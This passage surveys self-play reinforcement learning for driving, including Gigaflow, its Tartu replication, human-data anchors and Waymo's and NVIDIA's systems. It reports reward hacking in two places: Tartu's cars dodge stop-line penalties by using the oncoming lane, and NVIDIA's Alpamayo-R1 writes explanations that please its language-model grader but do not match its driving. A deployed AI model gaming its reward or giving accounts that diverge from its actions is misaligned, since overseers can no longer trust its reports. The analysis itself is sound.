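A machine with eight graphics processors runs 38,400 of these worlds at once. In an hour, the agents together cover 7.2 million km, or 42 years of driving. The full training run took just under ten days and covered 1.6 billion km. The team estimates a cost of less than $5 per million km, which puts the full run at under $8,000.

Gigaflow trains its policy using PPO with advantage filtering. Most driving is uneventful, and the value network soon predicts its return almost exactly. These uneventful steps have advantages close to zero and barely change the policy, but they take as much computing as any other step. Gigaflow therefore discards every step whose advantage, positive or negative, is smaller than 1 per cent of the recent maximum. If that maximum is 2, it discards a step with an advantage of 0.01 and keeps one with −0.3. The filter removes about 80 per cent of steps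 and makes training 2.3 times faster. In a shorter comparison, the policy trained without the filter also ended up worse, and failed to reach up to 5 per cent of its goals in time.

Difficult manoeuvres appeared late in training. In one test, the team closed roads so that three streams of traffic had to merge into one without traffic lights. Early in training, only the cars turning right got through. All the cars got through reliably only after the full 1.6 billion km of training.

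### The reward terms and their random weights

Gigaflow's reward adds up ten terms. Most have a weight, α, that the simulator draws at random for each agent at the start of an episode:

| Event | Reward | Range of α |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | 1 | Fixed |
| Collision | −(α + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −α | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −α | 0 to 1 |
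| Harsh acceleration, braking or cornering | −α per step for each limit exceeded | 0 to 0.1 |
| Facing against the direction of the lane | Up to −α per second, and more at speed | 0.00025 to 0.025 |
| Straying from the preferred line in the lane | Roughly −α per second for each metre | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Reversing | −α per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Driving along the lane faster than 2.5 m/s | Up to 0.0025 per second | Fixed |
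| Being in motion | −0.000025 per second | Fixed |

The simulator also varies how close an agent must get to a goal, from 2 to 12 metres, and moves the agent's preferred line up to half a metre from the middle of the lane.

An agent with a collision weight of 2.8 and a red-light weight of 0.9 learns to drive carefully, while one with weights of 0.2 and 0.05 takes risks and runs red lights. The shared network receives each agent's weights as input because an action that raises the return under one set of weights can lower it under another. Without that input, the network could learn only a single compromise for all agents.

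The agents can't see one another's reward weights, just as a driver can't tell whether the person in the next car is in a hurry, so they have to allow for the possibility that another car will not stop. Gigaflow gets varied traffic by giving one network different inputs, whereas AlphaStar relied on its league for variety. After training, engineers can make the same policy more cautious by changing the reward weights it receives as input, without retraining it.

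The weights do change how agents drive, at least in a smaller system built on Gigaflow's design. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) drew collision weights between 0 and 1, so a tenth of the vehicles had a weight below 0.1. About a fifth of all pairs included such a vehicle, but 49 per cent of collisions involved one. The other driver's weight made little difference, presumably because a careful driver has only a limited ability to avoid a reckless one.

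By Knox and colleagues' test, even Gigaflow's strictest weights allow a lot of risk. With α at 3, a crash at 10 metres per second carries a penalty of 4. On a trip with one goal, ignoring discounting and the smaller reward terms, driving scores higher than staying parked if more than 80 per cent of trips succeed. The trained policy crashes on far fewer than 20 per cent of trips, for the same reason as CaRL's.

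### Drivers who do not look, and lights that do not work

Copies of one policy could come to depend on each other's good driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues wanted a defensive driver that stays safe without cooperation, so they added disturbances:

- Up to 5 per cent of agents occasionally stop seeing other vehicles.
- Up to 10 per cent brake sharply at random moments and then drive on.
- Every traffic light has its own random timing, so the lights at a junction may contradict each other.
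- The simulator removes a fifth of single lights and a fifth of whole groups, and in a fifth of episodes it switches off every light. Of the lights that remain, 5 per cent are stuck on green.

An agent gets no signal that it has gone blind or is about to brake, so it gives the others no warning. Training excludes data from these agents, presumably because the policy would otherwise learn from actions it did not choose or situations it could not see. The simulator also adds noise to the agents' movements and hides about half of the map points from each agent.

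### Why red lights lasted at most ten seconds

Red lights in Gigaflow last between 0.3 and 10 seconds, much shorter than many real ones. The team chose this limit because of discounting.

Suppose an agent is waiting at a red light with a clear road ahead, and a goal worth G lies just beyond the junction. Running the light costs a penalty P. If the light turns green after T steps, the two returns are:

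- Run the light: G − P
- Wait: γᵀ × G

Waiting is therefore better only if

G × (1 − γᵀ) < P

The left side is the value that the goal loses because the agent reaches it later. Gigaflow's discount factor is 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds. An agent can have up to four goals ahead of it, three waypoints and a destination, so the table also gives the extreme case in which all four are just past the light:

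| Length of the red light | Steps | Loss from waiting, G = 1 | Loss from waiting, G = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 33 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 1 minute | 200 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 2 minutes | 400 | 0.33 | 1.32 |

The penalty for running a red light is the agent's red-light weight, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With one goal ahead, 3 per cent of agents would gain by running a ten-second light, and 33 per cent would gain by running a two-minute light. With four goals ahead, even an agent with the maximum penalty would gain by running the two-minute light.

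The limit leaves this fault in the reward but keeps waits so short in training that agents with a substantial red-light weight never gain by running a light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that the policy also waits at much longer lights on the benchmarks, which they attribute to its reactive design. The policy has no memory, so a light that has been red for a minute looks the same to it as one that has just changed. A policy that could track time might not generalise as well.

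### Results on three benchmarks

The team tested one policy on all three benchmarks without further training. It received the positions of other road users as data, and the scores run from 0 to 100:

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier program |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

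The earlier CARLA scores come from the team's own runs of a rule-based program that also receives exact positions. Waymax, a simulator built on traffic recorded by Waymo's cars, has no overall score, so the team made one by multiplying a measure of progress by the share of scenes in which the car had no collision and stayed on the road.

CARLA is the least independent test because Gigaflow trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps. nuPlan and Waymax use real streets and begin each scene with recorded traffic, but simple rules then control the other cars, so even these results do not show how the policy performs around human drivers who react to it.

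Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed the remaining failures and blamed most of them on the benchmarks. In nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Nine were unavoidable, for instance because another road user appeared inside the car. In four, a pedestrian who could not react walked into the car, and in two, another vehicle ran a red light. In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The rules controlling the other cars caused about 56 per cent, since they could make a car swerve into the policy's car, and 42 per cent were already under way when the scene began. The team judged the policy to be at fault in the remaining five collisions.

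The CARLA failures are less clear-cut. Gridlock among CARLA's own cars accounted for 33 per cent of them, pedestrians and cyclists darting into the road for 20 per cent, and imprecise checks of stop signs and red lights for 16 per cent. Almost a third have no stated cause. The team also judged its own system, though it published videos of every failure it reported.

### Three million kilometres between incidents

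To test endurance, the team ran 50 copies of the policy together in simulation. On average, each drove more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years without a break, before it hit something or left the road. For comparison, the paper gives human drivers' rates as one police-reported crash per 829,000 km across the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco.

The test does not show that the policy is several times safer than a human. The other 49 drivers were copies of it, and all 50 had the highest penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights, so the test included none of the reckless drivers from the training runs. Every vehicle was between 2 and 5.5 metres long and at least 1.5 metres wide, so there were no pedestrians, cyclists or heavy trucks. The team had also switched off the noise in the vehicles' movements, restored CARLA's normal traffic lights and let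 the policy act 15 times a second instead of about three. The distance and time given imply an average speed of only about 20 km/h.

The human figures include crashes involving ice, darkness, drunk drivers and other people's mistakes. The nationwide figure leaves out minor crashes that nobody reported to the police, whereas Gigaflow's counts every contact. This difference makes Gigaflow look worse, but the simulated and real traffic are still not comparable.

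The Waymax results suggest that the collision rate depends heavily on the other drivers. Each scene lasts eight seconds, so the 44,097 scenes add up to 98 hours of driving. Counting only the collisions that the team blamed on the policy, there were five, or about one every 20 hours, which is far more frequent than one incident in 17.5 years. This is not an estimate for real roads either, because Waymax scenes are short and often busy, and its rule-based cars drive badly in their own way.

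KataGo also did very well against copies of itself until researchers trained an opponent to beat it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report no such attack on Gigaflow. They say they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception, and that nobody can claim such policies work in the physical world before testing them there.

### An attempt to repeat it in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu, Estonia, want to use a self-play policy on a real car in Tartu. They trained two small networks on a detailed map of the city, with rewards much like Gigaflow's. The networks scored 30 and 29 on CARLA's official test routes, against Gigaflow's 93. They were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's network and had at most 630 years of driving experience, compared with 9,500, so the gap doesn't show that Gigaflow's results are wrong. The network that scored 29, a transformer, hit other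 vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow did. It lost most of its points by breaking rules and taking wrong turns.

Some of the rule violations were reward hacking. In the Tartu simulator, the stop line at a traffic light crosses only the lane that enters the junction, and the penalty applies to crossing that line on red. Some cars drove around the line through the oncoming lane, which accounted for about 16 per cent of the red-light violations the team inspected. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines a violation differently. Sisask and colleagues can't explain why Gigaflow ran very few red lights with what appears to be a similar reward. They also found that the Gigaflow paper contradicts itself about stop signs, since its main text mentions a penalty for running them but its appendix describes one only for red lights.

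The Tartu team then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road that should give way. There were no collisions, but in 59 per cent of cases the car on the main road yielded. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome only once. The two copies of the policy had learned to avoid each other without using the rule that human drivers rely on. If one of them pulled out in front of a human driver who expected priority, the cars could collide. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call such habits "alien" and use a little human driving data to prevent them.

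The policy also treated pedestrians inconsistently. It stopped for 39 per cent of those waiting at a crossing. When pedestrians were already walking across, it usually passed behind them, but in 15 per cent of cases it drove in front of them. The reward contained no term for giving way to pedestrians.

### TerraZero: roadworks, jaywalkers and real maps

In July 2026 the company Applied Intuition published *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), a successor to Gigaflow that tries to fix its narrow choice of scenes. *TerraZero* points out that Gigaflow's roads are all variations on a few artificial towns, and that it has no construction zones, crashed cars or jaywalkers. It also criticizes Gigaflow for moving every road user by the same equations, as does *SHRED* (2026), another self-play system.

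TerraZero takes road layouts from real maps and fills them with generated scenes. Copies of the policy share the road with rule-based cars, parked vehicles, traffic cones, crash sites and jaywalking pedestrians. The reward follows Gigaflow's, with randomly drawn weights, but the penalties for traffic offences are fixed and much higher, at 5 for a stop-line violation and at least 3 for running a red light. At Gigaflow's discount factor, a penalty of 3 would outweigh the reward lost by reaching a single goal later, however long the light stayed red.

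TerraZero scored 94.2 on nuPlan, slightly ahead of Gigaflow's 93.8, but it had trained on nuPlan's maps and Gigaflow had not. TerraZero's result on InterPlan is more impressive. That benchmark adds roadworks, accidents, jaywalkers and other rare situations to nuPlan scenes, and one rule-based planner that scores 92 on ordinary nuPlan scenes scores only 42 on it. TerraZero scored 70.9, while the best earlier program, also rule-based, scored 63.7.

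On a larger set of InterPlan scenes, TerraZero scored 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions and 67.1 for progress along the route. In unusual scenes like these, it mostly avoids causing collisions but often fails to get through. Wu and colleagues did not test it on a real car.

### NOMAD: learning a new city from its map

A policy that imitates drivers in one city can fail in another, especially where people drive on the other side of the road. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained on recordings from Boston that reached its goal in only 42 per cent of simulated scenes from Singapore. The researchers then used their method, NOMAD, to continue the training by self-play on a map of Singapore, with typical speeds and traffic density but no recordings of its drivers. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal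 and −0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. The success rate rose to between 87 and 94 per cent, depending on which version of the policy they picked.

| Cause of failure, Boston policy in Singapore | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road, with or without a collision | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Ran out of time | 20.5% | 6.5% |
| Collision only | 1.2% | 0.4% |

NOMAD still depends on human data, because it starts from the Boston policy and, like AlphaStar, is penalized for moving away from its human-like starting point. When Wang and colleagues left out both the Boston policy and the penalty, a policy trained by self-play on the Singapore map reached almost every goal but drove less like a human. Self-play in Boston alone helped much less in Singapore, so training on the Singapore map mattered.

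In the main tests, the same policy controlled every moving vehicle, as in Gigaflow's endurance test. The success rates therefore measure how well the policy handles unfamiliar roads more than how well it deals with Singapore's drivers. Wang and colleagues describe the method as a way to adapt a policy with few resources and do not claim that the result is ready for use.

### Gigapixel: driving from camera images

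Gigaflow's policy needs a list of positions, while end-to-end networks work from images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses Gigapixel, a simulator that draws the view from each car. The images are crude, with vehicles as boxes and lanes as flat strips, but one graphics processor can produce and process about 50,000 of them a second.

Training a large image network by reinforcement learning would still take too long, so the team divided the work into three stages:

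1. A small policy learns by self-play from exact positions, much as in Gigaflow. It becomes the teacher.
2. An image network drives all the cars in Gigapixel. In each situation it reaches, the teacher works out the path it would take, and the image network trains to match it. This is DAgger with a program in place of the human expert.
3. The team pairs real photographs with Gigapixel drawings of the same scenes. The part of the network that processes images learns to treat each pair alike, and the part that plans stays unchanged.

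With a small test network, the second stage reached a given level of skill in about 3,000 times fewer steps than direct reinforcement learning from images.

The team then tested the adapted networks in HUGSIM, a simulator with realistic images reconstructed from recordings. A network that outputs a single path scored 33.2, against 20.7 for the same design trained on human driving. A stronger design that chooses among 64 paths scored 38.5, against 35.7 when trained on human driving. But in the hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause a crash, the stronger design scored only 21.6, against 32.5 for its human-trained version. It gave way and got stuck, while the human-trained version often escaped by driving fast. Its collisions happened at an average speed of 2.0 metres per second, against 5.3 for the human-trained version.

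Gigapixel's drawings cannot show debris, bad weather or glare, so the planning part is never trained on them. The teacher also has data on vehicles that a camera could not see, and the image network can't always copy its responses to them. Rowe and colleagues needed no human driving to imitate, but their training scenes started from recorded traffic, and the pedestrians and cyclists followed recorded paths.

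### Plus: self-play for heavy trucks

Companies have also begun to use this approach. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the truck developer Plus extended self-play traffic to motorways and the heaviest class of American trucks. Speeds vary more on motorways than in cities, and a truck must choose its lane long before an exit. Plus deliberately makes conflicts more frequent, for example by ordering 60 per cent of the simulated drivers to change lanes at the same moment. Its driving system, SuperDrive, learns from the resulting near misses and from more than 7 million miles of human driving.

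Plus says that SuperDrive's safety is "now moving beyond human capability", but gives no crash rates or benchmark scores to support this. SuperDrive also does not rely on the learned policy alone. The planner proposes several paths, and a separate layer called Guardrails checks them for collisions and other basic constraints before the truck follows one.

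## Adding human driving data to reinforcement learning

In a two-player contest such as Go, suitable versions of self-play can in theory, with enough computing, reach a policy that does not lose on average to any opponent. KataGo's defeats show how far practice can fall short of this guarantee, and driving has no such guarantee even in theory. Road users have their own destinations, and they avoid crashes partly by sharing conventions, such as which side to keep to and who goes first at a junction. A policy trained by self-play can learn conventions that work perfectly among its copies but confuse other road users, as in the Tartu simulations. Researchers therefore add human driving data to reinforcement learning to steer the policy towards the conventions people already use.

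### A passing game with two good conventions

Suppose two cars meet on a road without markings, and each driver keeps either left or right. If both keep to the same side, as each of them sees it, they pass safely. Otherwise they crash. Each driver gets the same reward:

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Keep left | 1 | −1 |
| Keep right | −1 | 1 |

If a share p of the other drivers keeps right, the expected rewards are:

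- Keep right: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1
- Keep left: 1 − 2p

When p is one half, both choices are worth 0. Suppose a self-play policy starts at random and happens to keep right 51 per cent of the time. Keeping right is then worth 0.02 and keeping left −0.02, so training makes the policy keep right more often, which widens the gap until every copy keeps right. If the policy had started slightly below 50 per cent, every copy would have ended up keeping left. Either population gets the maximum score of 1 when tested among its own copies, but a left-keeping car scores −1 every time it meets a human who keeps right. More self-play training would not help, because keeping left is already the best policy among left-keepers.

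*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) found the same effect in a larger game. Ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting one another. Over 20 training runs, the agents developed two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. The researchers also trained the agents to match 20 actions observed in the population they would join, two for each agent. This was enough for self-play to reach that population's convention, although 20 actions were far too few to learn the game by imitation alone.

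*Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) explains that human data enlarge the "basin of attraction", the set of starting points from which self-play reaches the desired convention. In the passing game, the reward favours neither side at the start, so a slight push from human data decides which side the reward then reinforces.

### Diplomacy: strong among copies, weak among strangers

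In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They all move at once, and they need one another's help to make progress. In the "no-press" version, they are not allowed to talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play, without human games. It was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, which is purely competitive. In the full game, its results depended on the other players. A program built on human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single copy of DORA struggled against six human-based programs.

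A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, presented Diplodocus. In its training and its search, each player maximises

expected reward − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

Here τ is a policy trained by imitation on human games, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which AlphaStar also used to stay close to human play. A large λ produces human-like moves, while a small one gives more weight to reward. When Diplodocus predicts the players' moves, it draws λ at random to allow for both conventional and more calculating players. It then uses a low λ to choose its own move, looking for a strong reply to the human-like moves it expects from the others.

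The penalty has to stay in place throughout training. When Bakhtin and colleagues started self-play from a human-like policy but left out the penalty, the policy still drifted away from human conventions. AlphaStar's penalty mainly helped it find good strategies, whereas the penalty in Diplomacy is meant to help the agent cooperate with people.

Diplodocus played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Every game had one program and six humans, all anonymous. Two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating.

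### Waymo's 2022 study: imitation plus two penalties

An early large-scale attempt to combine the two kinds of training for driving came from Waymo. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used over 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. Their policy maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] + λ × E[ log π(a | s) ]

The first part is the usual expected return. The second measures how likely the policy is to do what the human did, averaged over the recorded human drives. It uses the logarithm of that probability, which is 0 for a probability of 1, −0.69 for 0.5 and −4.6 for 0.01. Both parts guide the policy in situations that the recordings cover well, but the reward has more influence in rare situations, where there is little to imitate.

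The reward consists of two penalties. One begins when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle, so at a distance of 0.4 metres the reward is −0.6. The other begins within a metre of the road's edge and reaches its limit of −2 when the car is a metre past the edge. A parked car with nothing near it would get 0, the highest possible reward, so the car has to learn to drive from the imitation part of the training.

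Lu and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which scenes would lead to a collision or near miss, and used it to rank scenes by difficulty. The table gives results for policies trained on the hardest tenth. A failure is any scene in which the car touches something or leaves the road:

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
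|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recordings | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation in closed-loop simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the policy that combined imitation with reinforcement learning had a failure rate over 38 per cent lower than the better of the two imitation methods. Across all scenes, closed-loop imitation did slightly better than this policy. The combined policy also covered less ground, which gives a car fewer chances to hit anything. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance with little harm to safety.

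The other road users in these tests replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the car. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of the combined policy by cause. In 15 of them, a replayed road user ran into the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. Such collisions accounted for 6 of 40 failures under closed-loop imitation. Some of the combined policy's failures are therefore artefacts of the simulator, and its real advantage might be larger than the table shows.

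### Thirty minutes of human driving

Waymo's study did not determine how much human data such a method needs. Cornelisse and colleagues measured this in 2026, using self-play as the main source of experience. Their simple reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. By their count, Gigaflow needed nine individually tuned reward terms and several kinds of random variation in training.

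Training has two steps. The first fits a policy τ, called the anchor, to recorded human driving by imitation. In the main experiment, the recordings are 200 scenes of nine seconds each, or 30 minutes, all driven by experts at the wheel of Waymo's cars. The second step starts a new policy π from scratch and trains it by self-play with PPO, while the anchor stays fixed. Training minimises the loss

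L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ × E[ KL(τ ‖ π) ]

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy's network, L_PPO is the ordinary PPO loss and λ is 0.075. The divergence in a given situation is

KL(τ ‖ π) = Σₐ τ(a) × log( τ(a) / π(a) )

Suppose the anchor keeps right 90 per cent of the time in the passing game. The penalty then depends on how often the new policy keeps right:

| Policy keeps right | KL(τ ‖ π) | Added to the loss |
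|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 0.13 |
| 0.1% | 5.89 | 0.44 |

The penalty grows steeply as the policy stops doing what people usually do. It is small when the policy follows the convention 99 per cent of the time, so the policy can follow the convention more reliably than the anchor does. Diplodocus uses the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ τ), which mainly penalises actions that people almost never take.

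The average in the loss is taken over situations that the learning policy gets into, rather than the recorded ones. The anchor therefore still gives guidance after the car has drifted somewhere no human drove, though the guidance may be poor there. On its own, the 30-minute anchor reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37 per cent of scenes. The learning policy gained its skill through self-play, which ran for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

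Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes in which everyone else replayed a recorded drive. A collision counts as at fault if the car was moving towards something in front of it. The imitation baseline is SMART, a leading traffic model, with further training in closed-loop simulation:

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
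|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Adding thirty minutes of human driving data to training cut at-fault collisions to a third, and more data brought little further improvement. The remaining collisions were also milder. The share of collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, above which serious injuries become much more likely, fell from 23 per cent to 2 per cent.

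However, the cars left the road more often with the anchor, in 1.4 per cent of scenes instead of 0.6. Combined with at-fault collisions, the total is 2.1 per cent with the anchor and 2.7 without, a much smaller improvement than in collisions alone. Part of the increase in leaving the road may come from copying people accurately. When the researchers replayed the human drives in the simulator, about 1 per cent counted as leaving the road, perhaps because of errors in the maps or recordings.

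The 30-minute figure also excludes some human data. The self-play scenes came from up to 50,000 recordings of real traffic, which supplied the roads, starting positions and destinations. With only ten such scenes and the same 30-minute anchor, the at-fault rate was 14 per cent. Recordings of this kind are cheaper than good driving demonstrations, but the method needs a lot of them.

### Better manners or lower speed

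The policy trained without human data drove very fast. It finished a scene in an average of 38 steps, each a tenth of a second long, while the policy with the anchor took 64. Discounting explains this speed, because reaching the goal sooner earns a higher return. At a discount factor of 0.99, a goal reached after 38 steps is worth 0.68 and one reached after 64 steps is worth 0.53. The anchor in effect makes the policy give up some of that return and drive at a more human pace.

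This makes the drop in collisions harder to interpret. Cornelisse and colleagues report that the anchored cars kept longer gaps, cut in less and gave way at junctions, as one would hope. But slower cars also collide less, whatever conventions they follow, and the study does not separate the effect of these habits from the effect of lower speed.

Replayed humans also can't fully test coordination, because they never slow down to let the car in or hesitate when it does something odd. The researchers ran a second test with simple rule-based cars that brake for a vehicle ahead. On the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the 30-minute anchor cut at-fault collisions from 4.9 to 2.6 per cent among replayed humans, but only from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent among the rule-based cars. This second test is also limited, since rule-based cars may not react as people would.

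The policy is also far from ready for real streets. It gets no information about traffic lights, and it has an at-fault collision in 0.7 per cent of nine-second scenes, or about one every 20 minutes. The experiment is better read as a measurement of how little demonstration data self-play needs to become more human-like.

### SPACeR: a large model as the anchor

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) had earlier taken the opposite approach to the anchor, using a large imitation model trained on Waymo's full public data set. The anchor's input covers the whole traffic scene, while each self-play agent's input covers only its surroundings. The aim is to produce realistic traffic for testing other driving systems, so speed matters. The trained policy has about 65,000 adjustable numbers, a fiftieth as many as the imitation model, and simulates 212 scenes a second instead of 22.5.

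SPACeR can use its anchor τ, a model of human driving, in two ways. It can add log τ(a) to the reward for every action, which rewards the agent for doing what a human would probably do, or it can add a penalty on KL(π ‖ τ), the divergence of the agent's policy π from the anchor. Waymo's benchmark for simulated traffic scores realism from 0 to 1, and in one comparison agents trained with the plain driving reward scored 0.70. Adding the reward for likely actions gave 0.69, and adding the penalty gave 0.73. Real drivers in the same situation do different things, and the penalty preserves that variety, while the added reward pushes agents towards the single most likely action.

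The full method scored 0.74, against 0.77 for the best imitation model. A much smaller anchor scored only 0.64 itself but still produced a policy that scored 0.73. This is consistent with the finding that a weak anchor fitted to 30 minutes of driving was good enough. Cornelisse and colleagues object that SPACeR's main experiments replayed real pedestrians and cyclists during training, so some of the realism may come from the replay rather than the anchor.

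Realism scores can also be misleading. Chang and colleagues show a scene where the benchmark marked their agent down for continuing along the road when the recorded driver had turned into a car park. SMART, trained on 52 days of driving, scored higher for realism than the 30-minute policy (0.755 against 0.725) but had more than twice as many at-fault collisions.

### RAD: practice in reconstructed streets

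All these policies receive the positions of other road users as data, but a camera-based network needs simulated images. For *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) produced these images from recordings using 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique that represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs and can render it from new viewpoints. From 2,000 hours of human driving, they picked 4,305 risky clips in dense traffic and reconstructed each as a separate 3D environment. They used 3,968 for training and 337 for testing.

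The network first learned to recognise lanes and vehicles, and then to imitate human drivers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with PPO alternated with more imitation. The reward had four penalties, and each event also ended the episode:

- hitting a moving road user
- hitting a fixed object
- straying too far from the human driver's path
- pointing too far away from the human driver's direction

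The last two penalties keep the car near the recorded route, because the rendered images get worse farther from it. RAD uses the penalty for hitting a moving road user to adjust only the car's speed, and the other three penalties to adjust only its steering. This makes it easier to tell which decision caused a penalty, but the reward therefore never teaches the car to swerve around a moving vehicle.

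Gao and colleagues varied the mixture in the last stage:

| Reinforcement learning steps per imitation step | Clips with a collision | Average distance from the human path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9% | 0.24 m |
| 2 | 13.7% | 0.27 m |
| 4 | 8.9% | 0.26 m |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.32 m |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.3% | 0.35 m |

The best mixture had fewer collisions than either method alone, so imitation made the driving safer as well as more human-like. One possible reason is that the reward would not penalise a car for stopping on the human's path unless a replayed vehicle ran into it. Imitation therefore has to keep the car moving sensibly, as in Waymo's study. The best earlier imitation-trained network in the comparison collided in 27 per cent of clips, three times as often as RAD.

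Colliding in one of every eleven dangerous clips is still a high rate, although the other road users could not react and may have caused some of the crashes. The reconstructions are also weakest for pedestrians and in poor light, where a camera-based network most needs training.

### Alpamayo-R1: rewards for explaining a decision

In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the chip maker NVIDIA describes a network that writes a short explanation, for example that it is moving right to avoid construction barriers, and then plans a path for the next six seconds. NVIDIA trained it by imitation on recordings from a collection of 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries, and on 700,000 clips with written explanations. The network's explanations did not always match its driving. In one case, the explanation described the car stopping at a stop sign and then pulling away, but in the planned path the car stayed stopped.

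Reinforcement learning was meant to correct this. For each recorded scene, the model produces several explanations and paths, and training compares the reward of each with the group's average. If three attempts earn 2, 3 and 4, the last becomes more likely and the first less likely. The average takes the place of a value network. A penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model again limits the changes. The reward has three parts:

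1. Reasoning: a large language model compares the explanation with a reference explanation and gives it 0 to 5 points.
2. Agreement: a set of rules checks whether the speed and steering in the explanation match those in the path. The reward is 1 if both match and 0 otherwise.
3. Path quality: the model loses reward for distance from the human's path, for collisions and for jerky movement.

NVIDIA tested the parts on a small version of the model:

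| Training | Reasoning score | Agreement | Average distance from the human path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| All three | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the explanations, the explanations improved but matched the driving less often. This resembles reward hacking, since the model learned to write explanations that scored well without driving accordingly. The agreement reward restored the match, but only the reward for path quality greatly reduced close encounters. Agreement does not prove that the explanation caused the decision, because a model could learn to make the two match in some other way. The same kind of grader supplied both the reward and the final reasoning score, so the rise in that score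 from 3.1 to 4.4 partly measures how well the model learned to write what such a grader scores highly.

These results come from comparing single plans with recordings. NVIDIA also ran closed-loop simulations of 75 difficult scenes, in which the car left the road in 11 per cent of cases, against 17 per cent for a model without explanations. That comparison measures the benefit of the explanations, not of reinforcement learning.

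NVIDIA then put the model in a test car, which drove through city streets without human intervention. The model takes 99 milliseconds to produce a plan, including 70 to write the explanation, so it can just produce ten plans a second. NVIDIA doesn't report the distance driven or the number of drives in its account, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it.

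## Waymo's robotaxi: where reinforcement learning sits in a deployed system

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers without a human driver, and reinforcement learning is one part of their training. The company, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, described its system in three blog posts between December 2025 and August 2026. The posts explain how the parts fit together but contain few measurements, and Waymo has not published some of the most important facts about the training.

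### The Driver, the Simulator and the Critic

In the December post, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, the company divides its AI into three components:

- The Driver turns sensor readings into a path for the car.
- The Simulator generates streets and traffic in which the Driver can practise and engineers can test it.
- The Waymo Critic evaluates driving, both in simulation and on the road.

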